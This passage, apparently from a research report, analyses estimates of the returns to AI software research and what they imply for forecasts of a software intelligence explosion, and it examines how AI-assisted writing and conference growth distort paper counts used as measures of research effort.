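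The correction also assumes that better software doesn't help with experiments. If doubling efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs double and the threshold is 1 again, even under Cobb-Douglas. Whether it does depends again on the size of the experiments. Researchers can run more tests as training becomes more efficient if they test ideas on systems of a given ability, but not if they have to use training runs that take up a large part of the company's chips.

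### Spillovers

Both of Ho and Whitfill's inputs leave out work that contributed to language models. A count of language papers excludes research in other branches of AI. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, which lets part of a neural network add its output to its input instead of replacing the input, and so makes networks with many layers easier to train. The transformer relies on residual connections, and the idea owes a great deal to computer vision research.

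Adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, because many of them have nothing to do with language models. A paper on detecting lane markings would count as much as the paper that made deep networks trainable. Selecting only the relevant papers would require knowing in advance which ideas spread to language models, and the tags don't show this.

The direction of the resulting error depends on how fast the missing research grew. The estimate for vision suggests that papers in that field grew by 0.73 a year, faster than language papers. If a quarter of the relevant effort came from vision, the total grew by about 0.62 a year and r falls from 1.89 to 1.78. Including work on optimisation or statistics would raise r if that work grew more slowly than language papers.

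Measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing leaves out research done elsewhere, including the academic research that often inspires the company's work. Ho and Whitfill expect this omission to make r too low, because a broader measure would grow more slowly than OpenAI's inputs. They reason that universities probably added researchers and computing more slowly than AI companies did, and point out that private companies own a growing share of large computing clusters while the academic share of notable AI models has shrunk.

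If half of the relevant effort came from outside OpenAI and grew by 0.3 a year, total input would have grown by about 0.73 a year, and r would be 1.5 instead of 0.96. Ho and Whitfill do not attempt this calculation, because nobody knows how much computing academic researchers had over the years.

They also give an argument against including academic work. New algorithms from outside the major companies may be much less useful, because it is unclear whether they work with as much computing as the largest models use. If few of them do, most academic papers add little to progress at OpenAI, and the company's own staff and computing are the better measure. But academic ideas have mattered a good deal in the history of language models, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. It seems more likely that outside researchers propose many ideas and the companies do the expensive work of finding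 out which ones succeed.

### Researchers working in parallel

The Jones law was written for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that it holds when research effort grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. Under the formula, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time. They object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

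In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell proposes a version of the law with a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling rises as people develop better ways to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software for managing teams of AI agents. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, the usual threshold applies. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may still happen but would take longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress once without causing continued acceleration.

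This makes a low estimate of r more informative than a high one. If software improved more slowly than research input grew, as an r of 0.96 implies, Trammell's model also rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, so a reliable estimate that low would settle the question. If software improved faster, as an r of 1.89 implies, the outcome still depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

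### The proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistics on existing data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments next. They first propose testing how much past progress came from better training data, which Epoch AI counts as software progress along with better algorithms and training techniques. If most gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely, since automated researchers might not be able to repeat those gains. Studies so far have compared published models whose algorithms and data both changed. Researchers could instead train an old algorithm on new data, and a new one on old data, and see which change saves more computation. The result would not be conclusive, because AI systems might also improve data, for instance by filtering it or by writing and checking new problems.

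They would also give researchers different computing budgets at random and compare how much each improves the software. Random budgets would provide the instrument that Erdil and colleagues looked for but did not find. Suppose that teams with twice the computing and the same staff make 30 per cent more progress, and teams with twice the staff and the same computing make 15 per cent more. Then λε is about 0.38 and λ(1 − ε) about 0.20, so λ is about 0.58 and ε about 0.65. The experiment would replace a guess based on OpenAI's budget with a measurement, and it would separate λ from β. Measuring β would also require following the teams as the software improves.

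A related experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, a fixed stock of chips is less of an obstacle. However, testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much computing as training a leading model, and only a few companies have that much. Ho and Whitfill also warn that results from good experiments can still be used in a flawed model.

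Trammell suggests testing the limits of parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for the same length of time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. This would show at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The time would need to be short, because over a longer period it would be hard to distinguish crowding from the growing difficulty of the task.

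Companies could supply some of the missing information without running experiments. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide their research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. These reports would directly improve the estimate of the weight ε.

One reader of the post by Ho and Whitfill doubted that experiments on inputs are the right approach. The reader thought that existing machine-learning research probably covers most of the useful data already, and that it would be better to study the tasks AI systems would have to take over and what prevents them from doing so, such as poor generalisation or an inability to keep learning on the job. The first point is doubtful, since published research seldom assigns budgets at random. The second is stronger, because r describes only what happens once AI systems do all the research,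 not whether they can do it.

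## How forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use these estimates

The author counts from the 2024 study are the main evidence in Forethought's argument that AI software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of hardware. Tom Davidson, who had used a paper count in his 2021 forecast of AGI, published the argument with Daniel Eth in March 2025. They think software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above 1. They put the probability of an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if AI systems can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed from then on, and people don't deliberately slow progress.

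### Papers in a toy model, authors in the data

Forethought explains the feedback with a toy model in which all AI progress consists of writing papers. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. The model starts with one researcher, and the first doubling takes two papers.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. The value of r is 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second. A paper in this model is a fixed amount of work by definition, so the drift that biases real paper counts cannot occur.

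Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. The ratio method uses effort per year, but both grow at the same rate if growth is steady and exponential. Eth and Davidson's definition amounts to assuming that λ = 1.

Forethought takes its empirical estimates of r mostly from the 2024 study. Forethought gives most weight to the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and treats the results for chess, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming as less relevant to leading AI systems. It also cites a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, in which r for language models was at least as high as for vision.

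Eth and Davidson add an estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. To measure effort, they use American figures for 1970 to 2014, when programming jobs rose about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. They put this growth at around 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4. With logarithmic growth rates, the three series give values of r between 3.4 and 4.4. They urge particular caution about the result, and rightly, since most programmers never try to invent a faster algorithm. If the number who do try grew faster than the profession as a whole, this estimate of r is too high.

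Eth and Davidson then adjust r for things that the efficiency records leave out:

- Fine-tuning, better software around a model and faster ways of running it add to the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of 2.
- New capabilities that don't show up as efficiency might raise it by another factor of 2.
- Fixed hardware lowers it, because researchers could no longer run ever more and larger experiments.

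After the two upward adjustments, their best guess is an r of 1 to 4. After the downward one, it is 0.5 to 2.

The upward adjustments change only the output, but the input should also include the people who worked on fine-tuning and the other sources of these gains. Few people did such work ten years ago, so their number has probably grown faster than the field. Suppose that counting these gains doubles the growth of output in vision. If input growth stayed at 0.64 a year, r would rise from 1.45 to 2.9. If counting the people behind the gains also raised input growth to 0.90 a year, r would be about 2.05.

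The downward adjustment is a judgement, and it is fairly mild. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, halving r is correct if computing has a weight of one half in research. The weight of two thirds from OpenAI's budget would reduce the range from 1–4 to 0.3–1.3, mostly below the threshold.

Forethought has some reasons for making only a small reduction. Better software means each experiment needs less computing, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But Eth and Davidson also give a reason to expect a larger reduction. As computing grew, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ones. With fixed hardware, they would have no new scales to explore.

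### How r sets the length of each doubling

A small change in r can turn acceleration into slowdown. If λ = 1 and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The first part, 2^(1/r), is the growth in the work that a doubling requires. Dividing it by 2 accounts for the doubled number of researchers.

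In Forethought's example, the first doubling of software takes one month. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each later doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The table uses the same starting point for three of the estimates of r. In the last two columns, computing is fixed and has a weight of two thirds, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/3) times as long as the one before. This assumes that each measure of effort tracks labour and computing combined.

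| Measure of effort | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Relative length, computing fixed | Time for ten doublings, computing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.72 | 3.5 months | 1.15 | 20 months |
| Authors in computer vision | 1.45 | 0.81 | 4.6 months | 1.28 | 3.2 years |
| OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | 1.03 | 11 months | 1.63 | 18 years |

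Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. If labour is the only constraint, measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing instead of by paper counts triples the forecast time to reach that improvement. If computing is also a constraint, the same change lengthens the forecast from 20 months to 18 years, so the choice of measure matters more in this less explosive case.

(Putting a third of 0.96, or 0.32, into the simpler formula would make each doubling 4.4 times as long as the last. This exaggerates the slowdown, because the simpler formula assumes that research effort doubles along with the number of AI researchers.)

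Progress just below the threshold of r = 1 at first looks much like progress just above it. With an r of 0.96, each doubling takes only 3 per cent longer than the last, so for the first year a forecaster could hardly distinguish this from an r of 1.04. A λ below 1 makes the difference smaller still, because λ multiplies the exponent in the simpler formula. With the exponents fitted to computer chess, each doubling would take 6 per cent longer than the one before.

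### Research effort in dollars

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses money as the research input. It applies the Jones law to software efficiency, with investment in software research as I, and uses an equation of the same form for hardware. Users can change the returns to research and many other settings to see how output, investment and automation change.

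An r estimated from author counts cannot be used directly in this equation. If spending per author rises, total spending grows faster than the number of authors, so r per dollar is lower than r per author. In vision, for example, efficiency grew by 0.92 a year and the number of authors by 0.64. If spending per author rose by 0.20 a year, an r of 1.45 per author would be only 1.10 per dollar. A modeller who used the author-based value would overestimate how productive research spending is.

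The threshold of 1 also matters less in *GATE*, because hardware does not stay fixed. AI systems automate tasks, the economy grows, and part of the extra output pays for chips and further research, so progress can speed up even if r is below 1. *GATE* also includes factors that slow progress, such as physical limits on efficiency and the rising cost of expanding chip production quickly.

### A calculation with company inputs

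Cunningham and colleagues define research input as staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that help with research, and use no publication figures. They assume that total input triples each year, because staff and experiment computing both grow at about that rate. They also adopt an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, so r is 1.

Combined with their estimate of how much software improvements raise AI capabilities, this means acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index increases research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

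They compare this threshold with a productivity gain of 9 per cent per point. That figure comes from taking the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spreading it evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8.

The result depends heavily on r. If research input had grown only as fast as the number of papers on language models, at about 0.58 a year, r would be 1.89. The threshold would then fall to about 8 per cent a point, just below the reported productivity gain of 9 per cent. Using a paper count would therefore reverse the finding that the feedback is too weak, but only narrowly, and the 9 per cent is probably too high.

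The growth of software efficiency is just as important. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of it, and the table shows what each implies if research input triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Effort each index point must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small systems | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest systems | 0.83 | 18% |
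| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the reported 9 per cent is again enough for acceleration. The two estimates that cover all stages of development give values of r that differ by almost a factor of two. Using papers rather than OpenAI's inputs changes r by about as much.

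The assumption that the fourfold gain was spread evenly over the 16 points is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more to research than the one before, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole gain came with the last eight points, each of those added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

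They also suggest a way to estimate the effect without surveying staff. It treats one more index point as equivalent to running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the AI system. The effect on total research effort is then 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. To produce a 15 per cent effect, that share would have to be about half the budget using the upper figure, or slightly more than the whole budget using the lower one. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. Acceleration therefore looks further away on this estimate than in the staff survey, although the figures for the value of a point are old and combine two studies of different tasks.

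OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this increase out of their figure for input growth, partly because their software estimate dates from 2024. Including it could change a newer estimate a great deal. If these systems made up 5 per cent of research spending while their use grew 100-fold in half a year, total input would grow at a rate of about 1.50 a year instead of 1.10. If software progress were unchanged, r would be 0.73.

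Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is very loose and meant as a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of better AI systems on the rate of software progress. The paper is probably most useful for showing companies which numbers to publish.

### Computing, crowding and training time

Even a perfect measure of past effort would not show what happens when labour grows and computing does not. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily one can replace the other differ greatly depending on whether they assume that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Since randomised experiments inside companies would be expensive, they propose that companies ask their research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing,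 or both. The answers would be guesses informed by the managers' experience of making such choices.

Fixed computing could also make new algorithms less useful. Much of the past progress in algorithms helped large systems more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training computing and the smaller of A and T counts. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it any further achieves nothing. Past data would show steady gains from better algorithms as long as T kept growing, and r would be a poor guide to what happens once it stops. On the other hand, researchers may have developed algorithms for large systems precisely because they expected more computing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

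Crowding becomes severe in the fastest scenarios. With an r of 1.89 and a first doubling of one month, the tenth doubling takes 1.6 days. In that time, 512 times as many AI researchers as in the first doubling do 27 times as much work. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so Trammell's limit on parallel research could slow progress long before the formula predicts a slowdown.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems quickly run out of useful ideas. METR compared people and AI agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Contributors' accounts suggest that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they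 are weak evidence about later systems or research that requires new ideas.

Training new models also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* lists the length of a development cycle among the quantities researchers should measure. The largest training runs currently last several months, so ten doublings in 3.5 months would be impossible if each required a new run of that length. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Forethought calculates that if the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, they fit into eight months. Davidson estimates that retraining would lengthen the time from the first fully automated AI research to far superhuman AI by a factor of one to three. That would delay an explosion without preventing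 it, unless shorter runs reduce efficiency so much that r falls below 1.

### How likely forecasters think acceleration is

Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, at least while computing keeps growing. They point out that Davidson's earlier estimates for hardware were also above 1, at about 7 for computer hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, although these figures may be too high. They also see no reason why the limits of AI software should lie just above human ability. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches those limits, so an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early.

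Skeptics mostly dispute the inference from past values of r to future acceleration. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates all fall below the threshold when computing is held fixed, and Cunningham and colleagues find that the current feedback is too weak, though it is strengthening. They also consider it plausible that AI systems will improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, while their research judgement improves more slowly. Such an acceleration could stall once the easily checked improvements run out.

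Surveys suggest that many forecasters take acceleration seriously without expecting it soon. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines hardware and software progress, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. These numbers are compatible with each other and with Eth and Davidson's 30 to 60 per cent, because Clark forecast automation, the METR participants forecast acceleration by a certain date, and Eth and Davidson estimated the chance of acceleration after full automation, whenever that comes.

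## The growth in AI papers since 2023 and the labour behind each paper

Estimates based on paper counts assume that the labour behind an average paper stays constant, which has become harder to defend since 2023. Language models can now draft whole manuscripts, and submissions to several of the largest AI conferences grew by two thirds or more between 2025 and 2026.

The arithmetic that links author counts to paper counts, rearranged, helps to separate the possible causes of growth:

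papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

"Papers per author" counts every paper that carries a person's name, so a paper by five people adds one to each of their totals. Dividing the sum of these totals by the average number of authors per paper removes the multiple counting. If the number of authors rises by 20 per cent in a year, papers per author by 5 per cent and authors per paper by 3 per cent, the number of papers rises by a factor of 1.20 × 1.05 ÷ 1.03, or about 22 per cent.

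Forecasters want to know about hours of work, which the identity leaves out. Adding them gives

hours per paper = hours per author × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

If each author in the example works as many hours as before, the labour behind a paper falls by 1.9 per cent a year. The paper count then grows slightly faster than human effort, so the estimate of r is about 10 per cent too low.

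### Papers, people and teams over the past century

New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder*, a review of research on scientific progress, includes Dashun Wang and Albert-László Barabási's comparison of the number of scientific papers with the number of authors. The two rose almost in step throughout the twentieth century, which seems to support using paper counts as a measure of research effort. The average author's name appeared on about two papers a year for most of that time, and on more in recent decades. Teams also grew, so the average paper had more authors.

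These trends cannot all hold exactly. If everyone's name appears on two papers a year while the typical team grows from one person to four, the number of papers divided by the number of authors falls from two to a half. A factor of four is easy to miss on a logarithmic graph of a century of exponential growth, where it amounts to a drift of only 1.4 per cent a year. This drift makes the paper count grow too slowly, whereas the current worry is that it grows too fast.

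In *Authors per AI Research Paper*, Poleg used OpenAlex to calculate the average and median number of authors on AI articles for every year from 1990 to 2025, and found that AI teams, too, are larger than they were three decades ago. Poleg warns that the number of names does not measure how much each person contributed. A paper may have ten authors because it took ten people to build and test a large system, which raises the labour per paper, or because a laboratory adds its director and everyone who commented on a draft, which does not.

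Larger teams can also make researchers appear more productive. For example, two researchers might each write two papers a year alone, then start adding their names to each other's papers. If every co-author gets full credit, each researcher's output doubles from two papers to four, even though the pair still produces only four in total. Splitting the credit equally among co-authors correctly keeps each researcher's count at two.

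Papers may also report smaller discoveries than they used to. New Things Under the Sun points out that scientists have strong incentives to publish, and that editors and reviewers decide what is publishable, so scientists who make fewer large discoveries may write more papers about small ones. Several indicators fit this. Between 1999 and 2013, for instance, the number of different keywords authors used to describe their work grew more slowly than the number of papers. But a smaller discovery doesn't necessarily take less work. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, a paper with a modest result may take as many hours now as an important one did fifty years ago. These indicators describe research output, so they can't show whether hours per paper have changed.

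### Submissions to the main conferences

AI researchers present much of their work at conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest, more than doubled in five years, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to three others grew much faster in a single year, according to figures from ICLR (2026), ICML (2026) and AAAI (2026).

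| Conference | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% a year |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% |
| ICML, main track | 12,107 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) | 104% |
| AAAI, papers reviewed | a little over half the 2026 figure (2025) | about 23,000 (2026) | nearly 100% |

(ICML's figure for 2025 comes from a Wikipedia article, *International Conference on Machine Learning*, and is less reliable than the rest.)

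One conference is a poor guide to research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimate software growth in language models at 1.1 a year. Dividing that by the average growth of NeurIPS gives an r of 6.7, while dividing it by ICML's growth in 2026 gives 1.5.

Submission counts overstate the growth in papers because authors send rejected papers to the next conference. ICLR accepted 32 per cent of submissions in 2025 and 27 per cent in 2026. If authors resubmitted every paper until it was accepted, a paper would need an average of 3.1 attempts at the 2025 rate and 3.6 at the 2026 rate. Submissions would then rise by 16 per cent with no increase in the number of papers. The number of papers ICLR accepted rose by 45 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for submissions.

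The number of accepted papers is also an imperfect measure of research effort. NeurIPS accepted 24.5 per cent of its submissions in 2025, about the same as in earlier years. When the acceptance rate hardly changes, the number of accepted papers rises with the number of submissions, regardless of any change in their quality.

Some of the growth may also come from papers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. AAAI met in Singapore in 2026, its first meeting outside North America, and about 20,000 of its nearly 29,000 submissions came from China. The programme chairs had worried that the move might reduce submissions, but it may have increased them by attracting authors in Asia who used to submit to other conferences, although ICLR and ICML also grew quickly.

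AAAI is unusual in reporting its number of distinct authors, which was more than 75,000, or about 2.6 per submission. In the identity, this ratio equals authors per paper divided by papers per author, so if the average submission had five authors, the average author appeared on 1.9 submissions. The same ratio for several consecutive years would show how much of a conference's growth came from new people and how much from more papers per person. ICLR makes its review data public, so someone could calculate the ratio for that conference.

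ICLR's reported number of reviewers rose by only 18 per cent, from 18,325 to 21,674. This suggests that the number of experienced researchers grew much more slowly than submissions did, but it is very rough evidence because the organisers decide how many reviewers to recruit.

### The additional authors and papers

In a post on its rules for 2027, ICLR gives some information about who wrote the additional papers. About 20 per cent of the submissions in 2026 had no author who was qualified to review for the conference. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review, and accepted the remainder at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. They expect many more such papers in 2027. (A quarter of 20 per cent would be about 980 papers, more than the 779 that ICLR says it rejected without review in 2026, so the two figures probably cover different sets of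 submissions.)

Newcomers are a normal part of a growing field, and some of their papers were excellent, as ICLR says. But an average newcomer probably contributes less to progress than an average established researcher, and a paper count gives both the same weight. The effect on growth may still be modest. If a newcomer's paper is worth half as much as an established researcher's, and newcomers' share of papers rose from 10 to 20 per cent in a year, quality-weighted submissions to ICLR would grow by 59 per cent instead of 68. The error would be larger if most progress comes from a few outstanding papers, because the additional papers would then contribute very little.

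Authors can also produce more papers per hour of work, with or without AI, by splitting the same research into more papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe growing concern about "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI makes the problem worse. For 2026, ICML required authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions to the conference.

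In 2027, ICLR will limit each author to 20 submissions, or to one if the author has never published at a major AI conference. It will reject any excess at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, so the limit for newcomers will have more effect. That limit also gives established researchers a reason to add their names to papers they did not work on, as ICLR acknowledges, which would increase the number of authors per paper without adding labour. From 2027, the number of submissions to ICLR will partly reflect these limits rather than how much people want to publish.

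In ICLR's view, much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools were good enough to play a substantial role in it. ICLR also reports that both new and established researchers are under pressure to use these tools to publish more, as jobs in universities and companies become more competitive.

### Output before and after adopting language models

The best-known estimate of how much language models raise output is by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) dated January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints come from arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

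To find out who used a language model, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites. They then looked for the model's typical vocabulary in newer abstracts. They counted each researcher as a user from the first abstract with that vocabulary onwards, and compared the researcher's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar researchers whose abstracts showed no sign of AI.

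Output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains, at 43 to 89 per cent depending on the site, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues infer that language models mostly save people the effort of writing, especially in a second language.

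Forecasters of AI progress can't apply these figures directly, because the study left out the main AI subfields to avoid confusing the effect of the tools with the boom in AI research. The study's method also has a serious problem.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that dating adoption by the first flagged abstract produces a jump in output even if language models have no effect. If a detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of the n papers that a researcher posts in a month is

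1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.3, this is 30 per cent for a month with one paper and 66 per cent for a month with three. The month of supposed adoption therefore tends to be busy. The months before it tend to be quieter than usual, because by definition they contain no flagged papers. If a researcher's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with a constant average, output in the month before the first flag is on average 30 per cent below normal. The later return to normal then looks like a 43 per cent rise (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43).

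Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed. When they dated each author's adoption of language models from the first paper flagged as using one, they found a statistically significant increase in productivity in 99.8 per cent of cases, compared with 4.9 per cent when they chose the dates at random. They then reconstructed the original study for arXiv and repeated it with detectors that could not reveal any use of language models.

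| Which papers the detector flags | Average rise in output afterwards (logarithmic) |
|---|---|
| Papers with signs of language models, as in the original study | 0.36 |
| Papers whose abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 |
| Papers chosen at random | 0.30 |
| Papers with "signs of language models" in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT | 0.11 |

Using the word "data" in an abstract cannot make anyone more productive, so the whole measured rise could come from how the study dated adoption. Renault and colleagues claim only that this design can't show an effect of language models, not that there is none.

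Their argument also casts doubt on the differences between groups, because the false rise is larger for authors whose papers the detector flags more often. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that after ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-generated sentences rose by 6.6 percentage points among authors outside English-speaking countries and by 4.6 points among authors in English-speaking countries. Researchers who write in a second language would therefore appear to gain more even if they produced no more papers than before.

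Other estimates have similar problems. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, cites an estimate that associates language model use with 15 per cent higher productivity in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2024, but that use was also inferred from the text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) examines 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. It finds that AI-modified text grew fastest in computer science and was more common among first authors who often post preprints. This may be because prolific authors adopt language models sooner, or because the models made them prolific.

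*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study by Kwon and Yang of more than 218,000 papers, which found higher output in computer science after the release of ChatGPT. The field was already growing quickly, so other causes are possible.

Faster publication can also be mistaken for higher output. The same review on the paper-review arms race describes a study of four preprint sites, which found that researchers submitted and revised papers faster after ChatGPT's release, particularly in computational fields. A constant delay between doing research and publishing it does not affect the growth rate when growth is steady. But if the delay shrinks from twelve months to nine over a year, that year's papers cover fifteen months of work, and the count is 25 per cent too high. Measured growth for the following year is then too low.

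Kusumegi and colleagues also measured quality by whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. Polished prose has evidently become a poor guide to research quality. The reversal doesn't establish that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, or that they took less work apart from the writing.

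### No jump in papers per author

If language models had greatly increased each researcher's output, the increase should show up in the number of papers per author, which can be counted without detecting AI text. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for this increase in about 20 years of arXiv records. The number of papers per active author, meaning someone with at least one paper that year, grew smoothly and did not jump after late 2022.

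Brand then separated authors who had posted on arXiv before 2020 from newcomers. After 2022, the established authors' output rose noticeably when each paper counted in full for every co-author, but was roughly flat when co-authors shared the credit. Newcomers showed little trend on either measure. For the established authors, papers per author and authors per paper both rose, and the two changes cancelled out. If their hours stayed the same, the number of papers still tracked their labour fairly well.

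This is better evidence than the studies that rely on a detector, but it could miss a moderate effect. If a quarter of researchers adopted language models and became 36 per cent more productive, average output would rise by 9 per cent, which is hard to see over two or three years when output was already rising. The measure also covers only active authors. Someone who uses a language model to write a first paper adds one author and one paper, so papers per author barely change, even if that paper took a weekend. ICLR's figures on submissions without a qualified reviewer suggest that such people could account for much of the recent growth.

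Most fields on arXiv show little or no acceleration in the number of papers. Brand also points to an earlier finding that the number of economics papers on preprint sites had not grown sharply. The main exception is arXiv's artificial intelligence category, where the number of papers more than quadrupled in recent years. More than 40 per cent of the computer science papers in Brand's sample mention language models or something closely related. Brand suggests that the biggest effect of language models on academic research so far may have been to prompt more research about them. If so, much of the growth in AI papers is a real increase in human effort, including from people who moved from other subjects. Some of the growth may also come from researchers choosing the AI category for work they would once have filed elsewhere.

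Brand found little sign that researchers used the time they saved to write better papers instead of more of them. In a sample of about 70,000 full texts, papers do not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Brand also had AI systems check 4,800 proofs from theoretical papers, reasoning that authors who used such systems themselves would make fewer errors that the systems can find. If anything, the error rate was higher in 2025 than in earlier years.

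### Papers written largely by AI

Newer data from the NeurIPS conference show a sharp rise in AI-written text. In 2026 the chairs of its position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field rather than new experiments, required people to write the papers substantially themselves. The chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a text into passages of 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage that contain AI-generated text. For comparison, they also ran it on samples from the datasets and evaluations track.

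| NeurIPS track | At least half the passages flagged, 2025 | 2026 | At least 90% flagged, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 28.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% | 42.7% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 5.6% | 43.7% | 0.8% | 9.3% |

Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2 per cent of the position papers, but AI didn't necessarily write every word of them, since a passage can count as AI-generated when only part of it is. With shorter passages of about 100 words, the share of position papers with at least 90 per cent flagged dropped from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent, though the detector also misses more AI text at that length. The chairs rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 per cent, without review. They asked for earlier drafts of another 123 to prove that the substance was the authors' own.

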